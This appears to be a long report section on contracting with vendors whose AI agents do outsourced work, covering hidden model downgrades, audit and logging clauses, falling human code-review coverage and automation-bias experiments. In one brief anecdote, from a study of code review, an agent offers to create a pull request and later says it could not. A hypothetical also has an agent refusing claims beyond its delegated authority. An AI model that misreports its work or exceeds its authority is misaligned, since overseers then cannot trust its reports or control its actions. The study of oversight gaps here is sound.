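Under the older contracts, a vendor could save money by assigning weaker staff. A vendor using agents can save money by running a cheaper model or leaving out a second agent's review, and the client has no names or CVs to check. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that a substituted model is hard to detect from its answers alone. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party takes a hidden action and the other bears the consequences.

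*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a provider that chooses both the AI model and how much computing to use on a task, while the client sees only the quality of the output. The provider pays for the computing and receives a share of the value. If its share is 50%, it gains from spending another dollar on computing only when that dollar adds more than $2 of value for the client. The same arithmetic applies to an extra review under a shared-savings deal if the vendor pays the review's full cost.

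Inspection can correct this, but its cost can use up the gain. Saig and colleagues give an example with two models. The better one costs the provider 1 and produces a result worth 2 to the client, while the worse one costs nothing and produces a result worth nothing. The client can tell the results apart only by spending 1 on an inspection. To get good work, the client has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves it with no gain. The financial report for a merger comes close to this case, because checking it took almost as much work as writing it.

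They propose starting with a cheap check and paying for a more expensive one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. For example, a client whose vendor uses agents to fix bugs could run a small set of tests on every batch and a larger set on some. In their experiments, such contracts served clients better than current pricing and still compensated providers.

Paying for each success sounds safer, but it has a weakness if the client leaves once the task is done. The provider then receives one payment however many attempts it needs, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, illustrate the problem with benchmark data on two older models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. The expected cost of one success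 is therefore

27.03 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 44.3 for the better model, and 8.05 ÷ 0.50 = 16.1 for the cheaper one.

No price per success changes that ranking. If the client can recognise a success, it loses only some time, since the cheaper model needs two attempts on average instead of about 1.6. But if the client's test can pass bad work, the weaker model's extra attempts give it more chances to produce something that passes but is wrong. Velasevic and colleagues design contracts that avoid the incentive to downgrade by tying payment to a running statistical test of the results. These contracts need a larger budget when good and bad work are harder to tell apart.

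These papers model companies that sell access to AI, not outsourcing vendors. A vendor that runs its own agents can make the same hidden choices, but it may also want to keep a client for years, which gives it a reason to do good work that a single payment doesn't. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that if a few AI providers come to dominate, only users with market power will get outcome-based pricing. Outsourcing clients seem to be in a strong position to negotiate. Jimit Arora, chief executive of the advisory firm Everest Group, told Sai Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that the odds were "very much in favour of clients". Clients could use that position to get access to records as well as lower prices.

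### Clauses that would let the client see more

Lawyers and outsourcing advisers have proposed several clauses for this purpose. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) adapts most of its suggestions from contracts for office work done by people. The example of the insurer whose vendor handles storm claims shows how these clauses might work together. The amounts are invented.

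The contract would define what the agents may do, which Mayer Brown calls a delegation of authority. An agent might be allowed to approve a payment of up to $5,000 but never to refuse a claim. The contract would also list triggers for human approval, such as a payment above that limit or any doubt about whether a storm caused the damage. These clauses need careful drafting, because an agent that wrongly concludes there is no doubt about the cause will not ask for approval on that ground.

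Next, the vendor would disclose where it uses AI. *Outsourcing in the Age of AI* (2026), by the outsourcing advisory firm ISG, recommends a register that records whether each use of AI assists a person, recommends a decision or carries one out. Changes that give the AI materially more autonomy would need formal approval. Mottau and McNamara add that clients should be able to see how the vendor divides responsibilities between agents and people. They also advise clients to find out whether their current vendors use AI without contract terms to govern it.

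A decision log would record what the agents did on each claim, and an audit right would let the insurer read it. For projects in which an outside firm builds agents into a client's own systems, Mayer Brown lists records the client should be able to obtain, including the agents' instructions, the tools they used and the version of the model. The model version matters because the insurer could use it to detect a switch to a cheaper model, if the vendor's records are accurate. The contract should also specify the format of the logs and how long the vendor keeps them, since an error on a roof claim may go unnoticed until the roof leaks again. Regulators in some industries also expect access to a vendor's records.

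Finally, the vendor would give warranties, or binding promises about the service. In contracts for outsourced office work, vendors generally promise that their staff will work diligently and to industry standards. Mayer Brown would apply that promise to agents' work as if people had done it, and would add a warranty that the agents stay within their delegated authority. It notes that vendors generally won't promise perfect results. Like a penalty, a warranty helps only with errors that the client finds.

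Most of these clauses are about the agents. A log of a person's approval, like the older maker-checker records, doesn't show whether that person read the documents. A client that wants to know whether people still check its work should also ask for figures that vendors don't publish, such as the number of reviewers on its work and the time they spend on each item. Vendors could provide these without disclosing anything about their AI models.

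None of this is evidence of what clients and vendors have signed. *AI Changes the Terms*, by another law firm, Morgan Lewis, reports that businesses increasingly negotiate over human oversight of critical decisions, AI testing and audits, and compensation for AI failures. That indicates what clients ask for, but not how often they get it. Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that market standards for liability had yet to develop. The reports on the Daimler Truck and E.ON deals cover only payment, not logs, audits or human approval. A study that counted these clauses in a sample of signed contracts would be much better evidence, but contracts are usually confidential.

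### How 10,000 errors can meet the target

Even a precise service level can permit many mistakes. One of Mayer Brown's examples requires the vendor to process 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order. A vendor that handles one million invoices a year could get 10,000 wrong and still meet that target.

A 99% target may still be reasonable, and human teams may not have done better. But the percentage leaves out how large the errors are and how they are distributed. Ten thousand errors cost $20,000 at $2 each and $5 million at $500 each. People tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. If the supplier sends 9,000 invoices a year, the vendor could get all of them wrong and still meet the target, provided it made no more than 1,000 other errors. Under the target's wording, an invoice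 that matches a mistaken purchase order also counts as correct.

The target also affects how much the vendor spends on checking. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would spare the client 5,000 errors a year, but if the contract pays nothing for exceeding the target, the vendor bears the cost for little return. The client could add a limit on the total value of errors, a separate limit for each supplier, or a bonus for accuracy above 99%. It should also check whether a fee reduction is its only remedy for a missed target, because the reduction may be much smaller than the loss.

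### When the client's approval moves the loss

Mayer Brown suggests that a client ask its vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of claims made by others. The indemnity would apply to claims that arise when an agent acts on its own and breaches its delegated authority or the contract's other limits. To make the request more acceptable to vendors, Mayer Brown proposes some exceptions, including one for actions that the agent referred to a person at the client and that person explicitly approved.

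Suppose the insurer's contract forbids agents to refuse claims on their own. If an agent refuses a valid storm claim anyway and the homeowner sues, the indemnity would cover the insurer's costs, up to any limit on the vendor's liability. If the agent instead follows the rules and recommends refusal, and one of the insurer's employees approves it, the insurer bears the loss, even though the agent may have made the same mistake about the roof.

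A fair argument for the exception is that an employee who can stop a bad decision should have a reason to look carefully, and that a vendor shouldn't have to pay for a decision the client made. Mayer Brown proposes a similar principle for AI projects in general, that responsibility should follow control. The argument is much weaker if the employee had no realistic chance of spotting the error. Someone who has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even without a break.

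The exception also gives the vendor a reason to refer more cases to the client than necessary, since each approval can reduce the vendor's liability. More referrals leave the client's staff less time for each one, unless the client adds people. A client that accepts the exception could therefore limit it to cases where the agent showed the approver the relevant documents and flagged any uncertainty. It could also agree with the vendor on a daily limit for referrals, with the vendor staying responsible for any cases above it.

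## Whether people still review code that agents write

Agents can write code much faster than people can read it, so code review is likely to come under strain soon after a vendor adopts agents. Without vendors' review records, the best evidence comes from one software company that gave researchers access to its records, and from open-source projects, whose code and review comments are public.

### What code review does besides finding bugs

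Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, trains newcomers, keeps colleagues aware of one another's work and helps a team enforce its rules, according to research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a reviewer at the bank's vendor asks why the card warning appears 30 days before a card expires. The question may uncover a misunderstanding of what the bank wants. Even if it doesn't, the reviewer now knows how the feature works and can maintain it if the author leaves.

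Studies from before agents wrote pull requests linked software quality after release to review coverage (the share of changes that someone reviews) and to reviewers' participation and expertise, as Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* These links don't prove that review improved quality, since well-run projects may both review more and have fewer defects for other reasons, but they do give a client a reason to worry if coverage falls.

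### How much code a person can read

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines of new code an hour, a speed chosen only for illustration. Then

share of code reviewed = (reviewer-hours × lines read per hour) ÷ new lines

If a reviewer can check 300 lines of code an hour, one person can review a team's daily output of 2,000 lines in about 6.7 hours, which fits in an eight-hour day. If agents raise that output to 10,000 lines, a full review takes about 33 hours, and one person can review only 24% of the code in eight hours.

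The team would need just over four full-time reviewers to review everything. If it keeps one, that person can either leave 76% of the code unread or read 1,250 lines an hour, about one line every three seconds. The team could also have a review agent read the code that the reviewer doesn't.

A reviewer who reads less of the code catches proportionally fewer errors. At Jones's 50% rate for an informal peer review, reading a random 24% of the code catches only 12% of all errors. With the other four checks from the earlier example unchanged, about 11 errors in 100 escape, compared with 6 if the reviewer reads everything and 13 if there is no review. If the agents make as many errors per line as the junior developer did, five times as much code contains 500 errors instead of 100, and about 57 escape instead of 6. A reviewer who can pick out the riskiest changes will catch more errors than one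 who reads at random.

### How the load has changed inside companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, covering 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

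| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

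Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and these were larger. If their average size grew as much as the median did, the company produced about 5.4 times as much code as before, slightly more than the fivefold increase in the example.

The percentages understate the growth in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of pull requests grew too. If the percentages cover roughly the same months as the volume figures, then 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, and about 99 had none. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but not enough to keep up with the growth. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

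Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The fall in human review coverage seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's decision to rely on automated review. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

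The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that code quality did not collapse, but these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

Other companies' figures also show a heavier review load, but they vary widely. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). According to *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026), they found that review time rose 49% at firms using coding agents, while code volume rose by up to 30%. The rate at which reviewers asked for changes also nearly doubled, from 13%.

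Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reports a much larger increase. Median time in review rose 441.5% from each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. The firms and methods differ, so the 441.5% shouldn't be averaged with the 49%. Longer review times also don't show that people read more carefully, since a change may spend most of that time waiting.

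Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that at Meta, the amount of code per change rose 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Many companies have turned to AI reviewers in response. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, according to Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026). It is unclear whether AI review makes the load easier to manage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation at one large software company between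 using AI for review and having less difficulty with review volume. That may be partly because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try AI review.

### Who reviews agents' work in open-source projects

Open-source projects provide far more records, mostly from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Their wider sample covers agent-written pull requests in all such projects in their data. The narrower sample is limited to projects for which they also had human-written pull requests, so that they could compare the two in the same projects.

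| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| *Of those reviewed:* | | | |
| Reviewed only by AI | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed only by people | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by both | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
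| *Of all pull requests:* | | | |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the wider sample, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. A person visibly took part in only 16%. In the narrower sample, which covers projects with both human and agent authors, a person took part in 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. The low share in the wider sample may therefore have a cause other than agents writing the code.

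The samples differ because they cover different projects. The wider sample includes all 9,616 agent-written pull requests from the narrower one. The other 23,980 come from other projects, and 74% of them had no recorded review, while 10% had a recorded review from a person. In many of those projects, one developer may direct an agent and merge the result without asking anyone else, though the study doesn't test this. The 61% seems to reflect how particular projects work more than a general habit of ignoring agents' code. The comparison within shared projects is fairer, but it doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

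Code with no recorded review may still have been read, because someone can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it, because they couldn't tell whether the approver had read it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, counting only written comments would lower the measured rate of human review from 68% to 21%. Counting every approval can overstate review, because someone can approve a change without opening it.

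Open-source projects may also have become more careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual share for human-written ones. At He and colleagues' company, review coverage fell, possibly because the company had a target for merging more pull requests, which volunteer projects usually don't have.

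But the 14% depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is more useful to a client, because a developer who misunderstood the bank's request will probably give the agent the wrong instructions and then approve code that follows them.

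### Fewer questions and more instructions

When people do comment on agent-written pull requests, their comments differ from those on human-written ones. In the projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Direct comments on the change or the process of merging it made up 66% of human comments on agent-written pull requests and 94% on human-written ones.

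People took part equally often in agent-written and human-written pull requests, but they wrote about 40% fewer direct comments per pull request on agents' work. In Duma and colleagues' data, this works out to about 43 direct comments for every 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 for every 100 human-written ones. Some of these comments have little substance, such as "thanks" and "looks good to me". Steering can also involve real checking, since a person may have to find an error before telling an agent to fix it.

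*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) began with a person reviewing an agent's code, so the findings about human review of agents rest on a much smaller sample.

When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions to understand it, such as why the author had removed something. For agent-written code, the share was 17%. Reviewers made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness in 33% of comments on agent-written code, compared with 12% on human-written code.

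It probably makes sense for reviewers to ask fewer questions about an agent's code, because the agent may not have a reason worth asking about. But questions can also expose a mistaken requirement or teach a colleague how the system works. If reviewers ask fewer, a vendor's staff may learn less about the client's software even when they review every change.

Reviewing an agent's code isn't necessarily quicker, either. Conversations about agents' code contained 11.8% more comments on average than those about people's code. In one, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't. The reviewer's first comment led directly to a related code change in 17.5% of conversations about agents' code, compared with 47.6% for people's code. Many of the conversations went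 on for longer, and the study counted a change only if the project eventually merged it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignored the reviewers.

Zhong and colleagues also found that review agents cover only part of what human reviewers do. Over 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, and very few asked about the author's intentions or explained how the project worked. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that review agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. These figures don't measure how many real errors review agents find.

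These studies mostly identify agents by their accounts or by labels on pull requests. If a developer pastes in an agent's code, or uses AI to write a review comment, the record usually attributes it to a person. All these studies could therefore overstate the amount of human review.

### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what they were willing to accept when reviewing code, which records of reviewers' comments don't show. They published the answers in two papers in October 2026. Both appear to use the same respondents, so I treat them as one survey. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

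Many respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* decide whether an AI-written change deserves their time before they read it closely. Rahman and colleagues report that 67% first require the change to pass automated tests, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% said they apply the same criteria whoever the author is. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic description, which 65% selected.

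In the survey, passing the tests was often not enough for respondents to accept a change without asking for more explanation. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% an AI's. For routine clean-up, the figures were 86% and 74%. Hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code from either. The effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the questions about AI always came second and were worded slightly differently.

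Respondents also described a more demanding standard for approval. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are enough | 41% | 24% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is enough | 29% | 55% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19% | 44% |

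If reviewers did this, each AI-written change would take them longer to review while the number of changes was rising. A reviewer who slowed from 300 to 200 lines an hour would cover 16% instead of 24% of the 10,000 lines in the example.

Reviewers in companies probably can't keep to this standard. The survey records what people say they do, and many of those invited were open-source reviewers, who can often postpone or reject a change that looks like too much work. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. That doesn't prove they were careless, but it makes it unlikely that most of them reasoned through every critical case. Even people who do look at a change can miss its errors, and not only because they lack time.

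### How far this applies to a vendor's private code

The open-source percentages are poor estimates of review coverage at a vendor. A vendor can set its software to block any change that no person has approved, and its contract may require this. It could then report 100% human approval while its staff read very little of the code. Its reviewers also can't reject a colleague's work as easily as an open-source volunteer can reject a stranger's, especially when the client is waiting for it.

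The company that He and colleagues studied is a closer match to an outsourcing vendor, because its developers were paid staff working on private code under pressure to produce more. But it was building its own product and would have to deal with any defects itself. A vendor's reasons to review code depend more on its contract and on what the client inspects. The company also put no limit on spending on AI tools and was unusually keen to use them, so most vendors may have changed less so far.

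Two findings seem more likely than any particular percentage to carry over to vendors' private code. Human review fell behind where output grew faster than the number of reviewers, and the same applies to a vendor. The number of approvals was also a poor measure of how much people had examined, and nothing about private code would make it more reliable.

A client with access to the vendor's repository could measure review coverage itself. The most useful figure would be the share of changes approved by someone other than the developer who directed the agent. The client could also count how many changes have a human comment that does more than instruct an agent. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes a way for organisations to compare the time to first review and the number of reviews per merged pull request at different stages of AI adoption.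 Those figures would help reveal a backlog, but they don't show whether the reviewers read the code.

Developers can now review a change in a conversation with an agent. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that the pull request, if there is one, then contains no record of that review. To count these reviews, a client would need the vendor to keep and share the conversations.

Even when reviewers approve code without comment, the client can roughly check whether they had time to read it. If the repository shows that one person approved 10,000 new lines in a day, for example, reading them at 300 lines an hour would have taken about 33 hours. The client can be confident that the reviewer didn't read every line carefully, though it can't tell which ones they skipped.

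## Why people approve an AI system's mistakes

A reviewer who has time to read an agent's work can still approve its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. Several experiments have found this bias, but its strength depends on the reviewer and the work under review.

### Two kinds of error

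*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of the bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

Suppose an agent recommends refusing a valid storm claim because it mistakes fresh damage for years of neglect. A checker who has the photographs and approves the refusal anyway makes an error of commission. If the agent marks suspicious claims for a closer look and misses a fraudulent one, a checker who pays that claim without examining it makes an error of omission. A code reviewer makes the same kind of error by reading only the lines a review agent commented on. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because the reviewer has no specific statement to test and must search the whole file.

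People can also reject output that is correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Making reviewers more suspicious of all output can therefore do harm too.

A reviewer who misses an AI system's mistake may have been rushed, or might have missed the same mistake in a colleague's work, so the miss alone doesn't prove automation bias. To isolate the bias, an experiment has to compare people's judgments with and without the AI's answer, and not all experiments do.

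### Why people stop checking

Checking an AI's answer takes much more effort than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of effort with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

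Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had expected. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That advantage disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for other differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong.

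Overturning an agent's decision takes effort, and a checker at a vendor may also have to explain it to a manager and will have less time for the next claim. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A checker might therefore expect less trouble for approving a mistake than for overturning a correct decision, although none of these experiments tested that in an office.

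A long run of correct answers can also weaken checking. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three figures either all right or all wrong. But three is a short run, and a checker at a vendor may see hundreds of correct answers in a row.

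Divided attention is another cause. Lyell and Coiera found that mental load makes the bias worse, though it also occurs when people have only one task. Searching through text or images is also tiring, and tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*).

People also differ in how much they trust AI. In Beck and colleagues' trial, participants with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did and were less accurate. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, though fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude questions.

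Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. The trial had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the 31% may mostly reflect how hard those errors were to spot rather than the influence of the AI. Either way, reviewers are probably more likely to miss errors in work that takes judgment. A claims checker, for example, would probably notice a mistyped payment more often than a misapplied exclusion.

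### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

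In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the risk. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets' training may explain their lower rate, but the study can't establish that, because they took the test three years after the public did, in 2025, and may differ from the public in ways the researchers didn't measure. Both groups changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would also affect people who check human work.

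The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count appears to include everyone who kept their answer, even those who were right from the start and agreed with the AI.

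People have more trouble when they can't judge the answer themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people with no special expertise to judge a chatbot's answers to questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, then discussed them with the chatbot, whose initial answers were right on exactly three of the four.

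The judges were right 55% of the time working alone and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot, still below the chatbot's own accuracy of 75%. When the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, they moved towards that answer on average, though only about half as far as when it was right.

Giving people more time to check the AI's answers didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they also received AI-written research guidance, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

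Deferring to the AI was reasonable in these experiments, since someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. But a client that pays for human approval expects it to catch mistakes, and these judges added nothing to overall accuracy, even with 20 minutes per question. This suggests that a vendor can't make up for its checkers' missing expertise by giving them more time.

### What developers miss when an AI reviews the code first

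Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI-written review helps a human reviewer. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers worked without AI in a third of the reviews, started from a review written by GPT-4 in another third, and started from a review that listed every planted issue in the rest. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had written it.

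| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (typical share) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. The extra issues GPT-4 raised were less serious on average. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and those issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. Developers who started from GPT-4's review also didn't save time or feel more confident.

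GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had then found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, their final reviews would have contained about

42% + (0.5 × 58%) = 71%

of the planted issues. They contained 50%. This calculation is rough, partly because the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. But the developers also commented on fewer different lines than those working alone, and mostly on the lines the AI had pointed out. This is an error of omission. GPT-4 missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16, and a reviewer who stays near the AI's comments is unlikely to come across it.

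The result also matters for the formula for escaped errors, which assumes that each check misses errors independently. If a vendor has an agent review code and then shows the agent's comments to a person, the person's check partly repeats the agent's. Fewer errors should escape than with the agent alone, but more than the formula predicts.

The experiment was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that review agents caught a steadily rising share of bugs during 2026. A better AI review should leave fewer serious bugs for the person to miss. Developers kept nearly everything in the complete reviews, which supports this. But people may also tend to miss the bugs that an agent misses.

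### Whether an AI label makes reviewers more careful

Experiments on labelled code suggest that distrust of AI has a limited effect on how people review, even when they know an agent wrote the code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 survey of developers in which 46% distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change with the label. Nearly two-thirds of participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the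 same criteria.

The study didn't measure whether the extra time helped people find faults. An earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that reviewers who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs, so the extra time may have helped somewhat.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label changed neither their ratings nor the number of comments they wrote. Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves. In other studies, reviewers less accustomed to AI rated AI-labelled work lower.

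The Microsoft engineers did rate code lower when its supposed author was a junior. A vendor therefore can't assume that its reviewers will be as wary of an agent's code as of a new graduate's. But wariness may not lead to better checking, because the engineers wrote no more comments on the code attributed to juniors. The results don't include how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

### Experts who check their own kind of work

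The strongest evidence of automation bias may exaggerate the problem for professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed studies of people making decisions with AI and counted nine that found the bias and four that didn't. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers judging matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work.

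Three more studies tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine.) All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the other studies came from participants who had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly.

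This is a good reason not to apply the results from online workers directly to an experienced claims handler. But the survey counts studies without combining the sizes of their effects, and a small study can miss a real bias. The tasks also differed, and most of the studies that found bias asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact. Tufano and colleagues' participants were nearly all professional developers, and most had reviewed code before, yet the AI's comments still narrowed their search. Expertise may protect people better from an AI's wrong advice than from its omissions.

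### A checker with 200 claims a day

Suppose the insurer's vendor has a checker approve or reject 200 of an agent's decisions each day, the same pace of 2.4 minutes per decision as in the earlier example. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, the checker will see about two errors a day. A checker who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time and would meet a 99% service level.

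The experiments give some reason to expect that people will check AI agents' work poorly. In the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed, people made more automation-bias errors when the system was consistently accurate. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on the AI's initial answer when they had less time.

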